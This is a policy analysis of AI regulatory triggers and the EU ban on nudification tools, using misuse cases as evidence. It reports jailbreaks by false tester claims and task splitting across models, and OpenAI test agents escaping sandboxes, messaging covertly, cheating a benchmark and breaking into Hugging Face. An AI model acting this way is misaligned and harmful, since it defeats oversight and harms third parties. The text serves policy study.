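To get round a rule, a user may lie about what they want, a downstream developer may alter a model that another developer made safe, and a developer may arrange its affairs so that fewer duties apply. Rules based on stated purpose fail first against all three, because each either writes the statement or can ignore it. Rules based on capability work best against a hostile user, but less well against a developer that tests its own models. Rules based on deployment context usually apply eventually, but often too late to prevent the harm.

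The table shows whether each trigger still works when the adversary knows the rule.

| Adversary | Capability | Deployment context | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| User with a harmful aim | Yes, if the rule lists the ability | Yes, but usually after the harm | No |
| Downstream developer who alters a model | Only if someone else tests the altered version | Yes for a product on sale, late for a private copy | No, unless the seller has to advertise the harmful use |
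| Developer avoiding duties | Yes if outsiders test, doubtful if it tests itself | Mostly for its customers | No, unless officials can look beyond its documents |

### Hackers who said they were testers

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

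Human operators chose the targets, and software they had built divided the work among several copies of Claude. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it took. In one example, it worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. Claude also claimed to have passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

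Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and gave it small technical tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic caught them because the attack went on long enough for its monitoring to detect the pattern. Over the next ten days, the company traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and the authorities.

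Outsiders have reason to doubt the 80–90% figure. It is Anthropic's own estimate, and the company named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as server addresses, that would let other investigators check it. Anthropic also sells Claude for cyber defence, and its account of the attack advises security teams to adopt AI. But the choice of trigger depends on the deception, which worked whatever share of the work Claude did.

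A rule based on stated purpose could not have identified the misuse, because Anthropic offered Claude Code for programming throughout and the operators lied about their own purpose. A rule based on deployment context applied from the first break-in, since hacking is a crime, but for a while nobody who could enforce it knew about the hacking. Testers could find only the model's capability before release, and nothing the operators said later could change it.

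The rule still has to list the right ability at the right level. Anthropic's current compliance framework has two tiers for hacking. A model is in the lower tier if it gives meaningful help with known techniques but needs people to complete large operations, and in the upper tier if it can run novel operations entirely by itself. Claude's part in the 2025 campaign fits the lower tier, because people approved the main steps. Claude Mythos 5 is also in the lower tier. A law that applied only to the upper tier would have missed both.

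### Combining safe models

An attacker can also divide a job among different models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) broke harmful tasks into parts and gave each part to the model best suited to it. For example, a capable model with good safeguards could solve the difficult but harmless parts, and a weaker model with poor safeguards could do the easy but malicious ones. Together, the models produced vulnerable code, hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either could alone.

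For example, suppose a task has one hard, innocent-looking step and one easy, openly malicious step. A strong model succeeds at the hard step 90% of the time but always refuses the malicious one. A weak model never refuses, but it succeeds at the hard step only 5% of the time and at the easy step 90% of the time.

- Strong model alone: 0%
- Weak model alone: 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%
- Both together: 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

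A rule that judges a model by whether it produces harmful output would pass the strong model, which never produces any. A capability test would do better, because testers often use a version that doesn't refuse requests and would see that the model can do the hard step. The developer would then have a duty to block dangerous requests, but this usual safeguard would fail because none of the requests the model received would look dangerous. Two models that each fall below a capability threshold might also cross it together, so testers should let a model work with any other models an attacker could get.

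The models in the 2024 experiments are now old, but people have since done something similar in practice. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. When Claude would refuse a biology request, the platform sent it to another company's more permissive model. One project aimed to change how easily the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic does not say that the scientists meant harm, and such research can help with vaccines. Anthropic could see only the requests that reached Claude, so a rule that made each developer judge its own model's answers would have left nobody responsible for the whole project.

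Later research has turned to defences, as in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025). Models have also become better at considering a conversation as a whole. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user asked Mythos 5 for the parts of a fake grassroots campaign one at a time, and the model refused the later requests because of what the earlier ones had produced. This can't help when the user spreads the requests across several companies' models. To detect that, companies would have to compare what they see, which Anthropic sometimes does with other developers after it finds a case. Routine comparison would mean sharing much more information about innocent users.

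### What it costs to break a safeguard

A capability trigger requires the developer to add safeguards, which a hostile user can then attack. Based on several kinds of test, Anthropic judges Fable 5's hacking safeguards extremely difficult to break. It expects them to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts.

In one test, an automated attacker tried to get different models to complete short hacking tasks, splitting them into smaller pieces where that helped. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. In a public contest, people made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks most or all of the forbidden tasks at once. Two attempts succeeded, each on one of the simpler tasks. None of the 2,000 submissions to a private contest succeeded.

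The contests put less pressure on the safeguards than a real attacker would. Participants could not automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. Those in the public contest attacked Opus 4.8, which had similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5 itself.

The UK AI Security Institute had more success with Fable 5. Within a few hours, its testers could get the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several malicious steps in a row, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task. These were interim results, and the Institute was still improving its attack. Anthropic's verdict therefore seems fair for a whole operation but too generous for individual questions.

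Soon after the launch on 9 June 2026, Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws, which suggests that the bypass gave attackers little extra capability. A new classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it flags more innocent programming requests.

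Attackers can choose the model whose safeguards are easiest to break. The UK AI Security Institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the hacking safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The research organisation FAR.AI compared four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and found that the cost of reliably breaking their safeguards varied more than a hundredfold. It found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000, a sum that would deter many individuals but is trivial for a state.

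At least one group appears to have looked for a less protected model in this way. Anthropic says that researchers at the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy Fable 5's hacking abilities, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which they thought had weaker protection. A capability rule therefore has to cover every developer whose model crosses the threshold, because strong safeguards added by only one developer mainly protect its own model.

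Ansari rates twenty controls that companies can apply while a model is in use, such as filters, rate limits and identity checks. He rates thirteen as adequate against a user with few resources, six against one with moderate resources, three against a state-level user, and none against a state that runs the model on its own machines. These ratings are judgments rather than test results. A second person checked seven of the controls and agreed exactly on five.

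### Someone who alters the model

Anyone who holds a model's parameters, such as a downstream developer, can train away its refusals (see the sections on compute and usage policies). Ansari points out that a hosting company's filters and account bans can still work after such a change, because whoever altered the model does not control the company's systems, but they do not affect someone who runs the model privately.

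The original developer tested the model before it was changed, so a capability trigger works only if somebody tests the new version. The EU's one-third rule on modifications will rarely require that test. Ansari rates capability evaluation as a good way to detect such changes, but warns that a capable adversary could skip the evaluation, submit a different model or disclose only convenient results. Someone other than whoever changed the model would therefore have to run the test.

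Companies can also copy a model's abilities without obtaining its parameters, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic says it has disrupted such campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February 2026. It attributes the largest, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July, to Alibaba. Anthropic also found in its own research that a model trained this way can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied answers hardly mention those subjects. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, and outsiders cannot check its counts. But if it is right about how abilities transfer, a regulator has to test the copy, because the subjects its makers asked about would not reveal the danger.

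Some downstream developers build a deceptive product around a model without modifying the model itself. Anthropic found a Chinese studio running more than 20 dating apps on which most of the "people" were Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio advertised the service as fully human, gave Claude instructions that read like those of an ordinary companion app, and made its apps behave differently while app stores were reviewing them.

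Every statement of purpose in this case was false, so a rule based on stated purpose would not have helped. Neither would a capability threshold, because charming conversation is not on any list of dangerous abilities. A rule requiring companies to tell people when they are talking to AI would have covered the apps from the first message. It would also have been fairly practical to enforce, since a product on sale needs customers, a payment system and a place in an app store. Someone who alters a model for private use needs none of these, and the authorities may not learn of it until the person causes harm.

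Stated purpose can still work against a seller that has to advertise the harmful use, like the seller of fraudulent letters described earlier.

### A developer that wants fewer duties

A developer trying to avoid duties can state that its product is not for sensitive uses, or keep its training compute under a threshold. But an official with the FDA's power to look beyond a product's marketing is harder to fool.

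Under a capability rule, such a developer can easily understate what its model can do if it runs the tests itself. It can use weak elicitation or interpret ambiguous results in its own favor without telling an outright lie. Outside testing prevents much of this. Anyone can test a model that is on sale, but outsiders need the developer's cooperation to test it without its safeguards, and they cannot test a model they do not know exists.

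Controls on use offer little help when the developer is the adversary. Of the sixty ratings Ansari gives for this case, forty-five are "not applicable", because the controls start after the developer has trained the model. Laws on deployment context have a similar limit. They apply to a supermarket that uses a developer's model to rank job applicants, and the supermarket cannot easily hide that it has rejected people. But the developer can leave most of the duties to the supermarket, or use its best models only internally.

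The ranking therefore depends on who is trying to evade the rules. When a developer runs its own tests and the harm has visible victims, rules based on deployment context are harder to evade than rules based on capability, even though the duty may fall on someone other than the developer. For severe harms, capability is still the better trigger, provided that someone other than the developer tests for it.

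### When punishment afterwards is enough

Supporters of rules on use can object that misuse has to cause harm somewhere, and the law can apply at that point. The hackers fooled Claude about who they were, but that did not make their break-ins legal. A law against breaking into networks also applies no matter which models hackers combine or how they alter them, and it does not need a new threshold every year.

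Anthropic largely agrees with this account of what makes misuse wrong. It writes that "what separates the legitimate case from the harmful one is context" when explaining why Fable 5 blocks some routine security work. Context is the right thing to judge, but the developer often cannot see it when deciding whether to block a request.

Whether punishment can do the job instead depends partly on the odds of getting caught. If an offender expects to gain G, and would suffer a penalty equivalent to F with probability p, punishment deters them only if

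p × F > G

A thief who expects to make $200,000 and would lose the equivalent of $2 million if convicted is deterred only if the chance of conviction is above 10%. AI makes deterrence harder because it cuts the labour an attack requires. According to Anthropic's 2026 account of misuse, potential payoffs stay about the same while costs fall, so more targets become worth attacking.

The chance of punishment may also be low. Some attackers in Anthropic's cases used stolen access keys, which made their activity look like the rightful owner's. One French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations this way. The operator of the biology platform returned within days of being banned. A Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine, is unlikely to be punished by Ukrainian courts. Ansari adds that a user, the company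 running the model, the maker of its chips and the data centre may each be in a different country, which makes it harder for any one government to act.

Punishment after the fact works best against people whom authorities can find, who have something to lose, and whose victims notice the harm and can recover from it. An employer that misuses a hiring tool often meets these conditions, if an audit reveals the discrimination. So does a company that sells a deceptive app in a country where it has assets. A rule on deployment context may be enough for these cases.

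It works poorly against a pandemic, or against anyone willing to die in the attack. It also fails when wrongdoers can keep what the model has given them. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles, hiding its purpose and splitting the work across sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that work without Claude.

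## Which approach does an unexpected capability defeat first?

A dangerous model can also fall outside a rule without anyone trying to evade it, if the model has an ability its developer did not plan. Rules based on stated purpose fail first here too, because a developer cannot declare a purpose for an ability it does not know about. Which of the other triggers fails next depends on what produced the ability and when people notice it.

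A model may develop an ability during training that no one sought, and the developer may find it before release. Or users may discover it later, as the hospital staff did when they found that the programming assistant was good at reading admission notes. Better tools, more computing time or other models to work with may also let an unchanged model do what it could not do alone.

### The argument over sudden emergence

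Researchers first argued about whether new abilities arrive suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one example, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and scores jumped at about 13 billion parameters.

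Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often created the jump. Many tests give no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, it gets a five-digit answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. With partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

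A regulator does not need to settle this dispute, because a smooth improvement in the underlying skill can produce a sudden increase in successful attacks. Real attacks are often all-or-nothing, like the strict scoring. If a break-in takes 32 steps, a model that completes each step 90% of the time succeeds in about 3% of its attempts, while one that completes each step 98% of the time succeeds in about 52%.

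A list of dangerous abilities also fails if nobody adds the right one in time, even if that ability develops gradually. Gradual progress gives warning only to people who are measuring the right ability and know how fast it is improving. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. The first rate implies 2.8-fold growth in a year and the second 5.9-fold. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends.

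### How Mythos Preview learned to hack

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the restricted release of Mythos Preview in April, attributes the model's hacking ability to its "strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". ("Agentic" means the model carries out long tasks by itself.) A product page with the same title adds that a model able to understand and modify complex software can also find its flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), citing Anthropic's security researchers, states that the company did not train the model for hacking.

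This last point rests on Anthropic's word, because only Anthropic knows exactly what it trained the model to do. It is plausible, though, because programming and hacking skills overlap closely.

Anthropic expected Mythos Preview to be very capable. Early signs in training worried the company enough to hold a 24-hour review before opening an early version to widespread internal use on 24 February. It could also have predicted some improvement at hacking, since earlier models had been getting steadily better at it. The size of the improvement was much harder to predict, and existing tests were too easy to measure it. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from a standard hacking benchmark, on every attempt.

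Harder tests came out only after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, for example to seize control of a program. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 of 898 known flaws within two hours each, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6. On ExploitBench, it gained full control in 21 of 41 cases involving the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. No other model did this with the same setup.

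### What AISI's tests found

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives early results from "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them.

AISI also tested whether Mythos Preview could carry out a whole attack on a company network, which takes 32 steps and which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI later used the same network to test Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed on a second network that simulates an industrial site.

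AISI later received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the model. This version took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial network in 3 of 10. The model's name had not changed, so the earlier, weaker result could have satisfied a rule requiring one test per named model.

Both simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

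### Whether Anthropic exaggerated

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had overstated the danger. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on several tests and had been released without causing a disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished writing exploits from finding flaws.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on exploits, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some comparisons that showed the two models level used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Others used tests too easy to separate the two models.

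It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In April, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, so people were searching much harder, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners.

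The start-up AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in an entire operating system. But if AISLE is right, much weaker models already had part of this ability, and few people had noticed.

### The same model with more help

Test results also depend on how much computation the testers allow. When measuring task length, AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under that limit, and all six without it. On the simulated networks, AISI allowed 100 million tokens and expected performance to keep improving beyond that.

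Software built around a model can also change the result, as it did in the speed-up test of Opus 4.6. On ExploitBench, one model from another developer gained full control in 2 of the 41 cases, but only with a proprietary set of tools.

### Taking the hacking material out

A developer can try to prevent an unwanted ability by leaving the relevant material out of training. Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it released in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that removing cyberattack material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

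The new model had therefore gained 57.5 percentage points over the old one, and removing the material reversed only 9.5 of them, about a sixth. This may understate the removal's effect, because differences are harder to detect when scores are near the top of a test. The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

Maier writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that the two models share the same base and differ mainly in later training, which included much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. The base may already have learned about hacking in pretraining, so the result does not show that removing such material from the start would fail. But it suggests that much of the hacking skill came from getting better at other tasks, which fits Anthropic's explanation of Mythos Preview. Because Kimi K3.1 Pro is open-weight, anyone with suitable hardware can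 train it on the missing material.

A capability rule could treat these two models very differently, but a rule based on stated purpose would not, because both are general-purpose models. A compute rule would also treat them alike, unless the extra training pushed the newer model over the threshold.

### The escape from OpenAI's tests

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July. It had run the test without the classifiers that block hacking in its public products, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The models worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. The sandboxes had no direct internet access but could install software through an internal server.

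OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. During training runs in May, agents had started leaving each other messages on the software server, and one had reached the internet through it. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. The leaders who handled a server outage in early July did not know about the messages, so they rebuilt the server and resumed testing.

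By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed online, and the next day agents used two previously unknown flaws to get further into the company's systems. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July.

The agents were looking for answers to ExploitGym. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

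Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that describing the models as having gone rogue wrongly shifts attention from the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test properly. They see much of the near-term risk of AI-enabled hacking as a problem of containment and deployment rather than capability.

OpenAI's findings support much of this. When it later ran the test with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in some cases by a hundredfold or more. OpenAI also found that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

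Woodward and Rogoyski overstate the case when they write that the models "did what they had been instructed to do". OpenAI had told the agents to exploit particular test programs. Some wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, and some refused to take part. OpenAI also found that the research model probed the surrounding systems more often as one of its training runs progressed, and that training had reinforced these attempts. An unintended behaviour had therefore developed in training, although it was a tendency rather than an ability.

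Capability mattered too, because a weaker model might well have stayed inside the sandbox under the same lax conditions. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, and the agents escaped by combining flaws nobody knew about.

The dangerous event in this incident was the test itself, so a capability trigger, which starts a duty when a test reveals an ability, would have come too late. The duty to contain the model has to start before the test. Either the model's training compute or the plan to run hacking agents with reduced safeguards could have triggered it.

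### Ranking the triggers

The table applies the triggers to these cases, with training compute separate from direct measures of capability.

| Case | Training compute | List of capabilities | Deployment context | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability appears in training (Mythos Preview) | Applies if the model is large enough | Applies if the list names the ability | Applies only once someone uses the ability | Does not apply |
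| Users discover an ability after release (hospital triage) | Adds nothing new | Applies if the list names it and someone tests again | Applies from the first patient | Does not apply unless the developer promotes the use |
| Someone adds tools or computation | Does not change | Applies if someone tests with the additions | Applies if the use is regulated | Rarely applies |
| Model escapes during a test (OpenAI) | Can apply before the test | Too late if it depends on that test | Applies if the law counts testing as a use | Does not apply |

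Rules based on stated purpose are the first to fail at preventing severe harm from an ability that appears unexpectedly in training, and rules based on deployment context are the second, because hacking laws can punish someone only after an attack. Rules based on a list of capabilities fail third, and rules based on training compute hold up best.

A capability list ranks above deployment context only because testers can find an ability before release and add it to the list. Anthropic's list failed for Mythos Preview because none of the thresholds in its scaling policy covered hacking by users. Anthropic had tested for more than the policy listed, and it chose to withhold the model because of the results. A less careful company could have followed the same policy and released the model.

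The order changes when the setting makes an ordinary ability dangerous, as in the hospital. Deployment context is then the best trigger, and neither training compute nor a list of capabilities helps much. Deployment context also does better when someone adds tools to a system, because its tools and access are part of its context.

### Do coarse rules last longer?

These cases partly support the claim that a coarse compute rule stays useful longer than a precise list of capabilities because lawmakers don't have to name the danger in advance. A 2023 law that listed only biological weapons would not have covered Mythos Preview's hacking. Mythos Preview presumably exceeds the EU's compute threshold, which dates from the same year, and the duties that come with crossing it apply whatever the dangerous ability turns out to be.

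But the advantage comes largely from the breadth of those duties. A compute threshold that required only tests for biological weapons would miss hacking, just as the list did. A list could also be broadened with a general entry for any ability that could cause mass casualties or very large losses, though this would lead to more arguments about what the entry covers.

Gains in training efficiency also make a compute-based rule outdated, but not a well-written description of a capability. AISLE's claim suggests that small models already have some of the skill behind Mythos Preview. The description "can take over a company's network without human help" will fit the same danger in 2030, even if training such a model then takes a hundredth of the compute. In May 2026 Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Some of those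 models may fall below a fixed compute threshold, but a rule that names the ability would still cover them.

Compute is therefore the better trigger until people identify a danger, after which a named capability is better. But adding that capability to a list quickly enough is difficult. Six weeks after opening an early version of Mythos Preview to its staff, Anthropic announced that it would withhold the model. A legislature would struggle to amend a list that fast, but an official who could designate individual models might be able to act that quickly.

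## Can one rule use all three?

A rule based only on capability, deployment context or stated purpose misses cases that one of the others would catch, so a legislature might put all three into one rule. The EU came close to this in 2026, when it banned AI systems that produce intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, and has applied since 2 December 2026.

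### What Grok did

In late December 2025, X gave Grok a picture-editing feature. Users could reply to someone else's photograph and ask Grok to change it, and Grok posted the result publicly. Many users asked it to show women and girls in bikinis or less clothing.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made the best-known estimate of the scale. It checked a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced in eleven days, and estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The figure for children rests on about 100 images in the sample, so it could easily be a fifth too high or too low. The group counted images of people in swimwear as sexualised. It did not look at what users had typed, so its total probably includes some images of invented people. The New York Times estimated that Grok produced at least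 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

The AI Act did not forbid any of this. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) explains that the Act's main rule on deepfakes was a duty to label them, which does not prevent the image or help the person in it. The code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models mentions intimate images, but lets each provider decide whether to assess that risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include image editing either. The Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, did cover X, and the Commission opened an investigation in January. But that law does not cover an app that undresses people in photographs without hosting the images on a platform.

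Euronews (2026) reported that by May the feature was available only to paying subscribers and would not show real people in "revealing clothing" in some countries, though users still found prompts that worked. Soares (2026) reported in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* that in June Grok was still generating sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

### The ban, clause by clause

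The European Union's amending regulation adds two points to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists forbidden practices. Point (ba) covers systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, for which consent is no defence.

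On their own, these two points would outlaw a great many image generators, because a determined user can get such a picture out of most of them. A further paragraph, 1a, therefore limits the ban. A provider breaks it in either of two situations. In the first, producing such material is the system's intended purpose. In the second, all of the following are true:

- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make such output "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible".
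- Getting the output takes no "significant technical modification".
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the output reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The first situation triggers the rule based on stated purpose. The second starts from capability, but capability alone is not enough to trigger the rule. The regulation's recitals, which explain its articles, state that providers may still develop the technical ability to make such images. A provider with that ability and good safeguards has not broken this rule.

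A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. It does not matter whether the system was built for this or whether the deployer had to get round its filters. Someone who gets a nude image by accident does not break the ban, nor does someone who uses a badly protected system to make holiday posters.

The clause on use may miss the most common offender. People acting privately do not count as deployers, so a schoolboy who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph seems to fall outside it. Criminal law would have to deal with him. From 2027 an EU directive will require every member state to criminalise such images, but the wording Seck and Maier quote covers only people who make them accessible to the public.

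### An app, Grok and an open-weight model

An app that advertises "undress any photo" falls under the first clause, even if it has filters. An app for making intimate images could stay lawful if it reliably obtained the consent of everyone depicted. The seller could quickly relabel the app as a swimwear try-on tool, which would make its stated purpose innocent, but the second clause would then apply. Investigators can upload test images to see whether the app removes clothing, and the seller can't change that result without changing the product.

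Grok has many purposes, so only the second clause is likely to apply to it. After the first few days of January 2026, the output was clearly foreseeable to X, and users were reproducing it on an enormous scale. But the ban does not cover images in which intimate parts stay hidden. Seck and Maier pointed out in March that many of Grok's images, such as those of women in bikinis, might therefore be lawful under the proposals, so the estimate of 3 million does not show how many images the ban would have prevented. Still, a provider whose feature undresses people as far as a bikini would be breaking the ban if it had no reliable way of stopping the feature there.

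An open-weight image model is the hardest of these cases. Article 5 applies to AI systems, and a file of parameters may be only a model, not a system. The recitals mention open-source releases when they discuss safeguards, so legislators evidently expected the ban to cover some of them. If the ban does apply, much depends on the phrase "significant technical modification", which the regulation does not define. Deleting one line of code to switch off a filter is surely not significant, and retraining the model on thousands of nude photographs surely is, but many users do something in between, such as downloading a small add-on that someone else has trained.

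Under the recitals, a developer need only respond to misuse after release with corrections that are reasonable given how it released the system. This is fair to a developer that took care beforehand, but it also means that a developer has less responsibility after release because it gave up control. Before legislators settled the text, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argued in *Addition to the AI Act*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, that whoever strips out the safeguards should be liable and that the altered version should be treated as a new system. The final wording mostly allows this, which works when the new provider runs a business that officials can find.

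| Case | Relevant part of the ban | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| App that advertises undressing photos | Intended purpose | Banned unless it obtains consent |
| The same app, sold as a swimwear try-on | Foreseeable output, poor safeguards | Banned if tests reproduce the output |
| Grok in early January 2026 | Foreseeable output, poor safeguards | Probably banned, though many of its images were outside the definition |
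| Open-weight model released without safeguards | Foreseeable output, poor safeguards | Banned if the release counts as a system and users need not modify it much |
| Website built on an altered copy to sell fake nudes | Intended purpose | Banned, and the website's owner is the provider |
| Studio that tricks a well-protected system | Use | Banned |
| Private person at home | Use | Probably a matter for criminal law |

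### What the critics want changed

Victims' advocates object to the requirement that the person depicted be identifiable. Belén Luna Sanz, a campaigner for women's digital rights, told Soares that it sets a significantly higher threshold for protecting victims. A face, a name or an online account can each identify someone, so the requirement should cause little trouble when a user uploads a photograph of a colleague, but it matters more when the face is missing. According to the recitals, this requirement and the requirement of realism keep the ban proportionate to its effect on free expression.

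The definition of "intimate" is also narrow. Silvia Semenzin, who studies digital violence, gave the example of AI-generated images that show Muslim women without their hijabs. The ban does not cover these images, although they can be a serious violation for the women shown.

Semenzin also wants the person who makes or shares an image to have to prove consent, so that victims don't have to prove its absence. The regulation partly meets this demand. According to its recitals, a system intended for intimate images should come with a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. Seck and Maier warn that such checks create privacy risks, particularly for sex workers, who would have to hand over proof of identity. A general image tool can avoid the problem by blocking all realistic nudes of real people.

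The hardest question is what counts as an adequate safeguard. Seck and Maier note that no technical measure stops every such image, and they wanted providers to explain their safeguards in enough detail for independent technologists to test them. Under the final recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the output. Unlike a fixed list, that standard can rise as filters improve, but a provider cannot easily tell in advance whether it has met it. Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the law, replied that most providers already have protections and will face minimal costs. She is probably right about most providers, but legislators wrote the ban because one provider lacked such protections.

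The European Commission has published only draft guidelines on how the ban applies. According to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, the public can comment on them until 8 January 2027, five weeks after the ban took effect.

### Who enforces it

The AI Office in Brussels supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems embedded in the largest platforms. Grok is both. National authorities normally supervise a small nudification app built on somebody else's model, but member states have been slow to designate these authorities. In June, Soares found that only eight had done so. Sadia Berdaï, of Luxembourg's data protection authority, told her that officials could not enforce the Act until their national parliaments had passed the necessary laws.

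Most countries have since appointed an authority, which they were required to do by August 2025. On 25 November, the Austrian Green party announced a letter from 81 members of the European Parliament and named Austria, Belgium and Croatia as the only countries still without one (Grüne, 2026). Belgium's digital minister replied that several bodies would share the work and that appointing them all took more legal preparation (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026). The Belgian parliament has not set a date for the vote.

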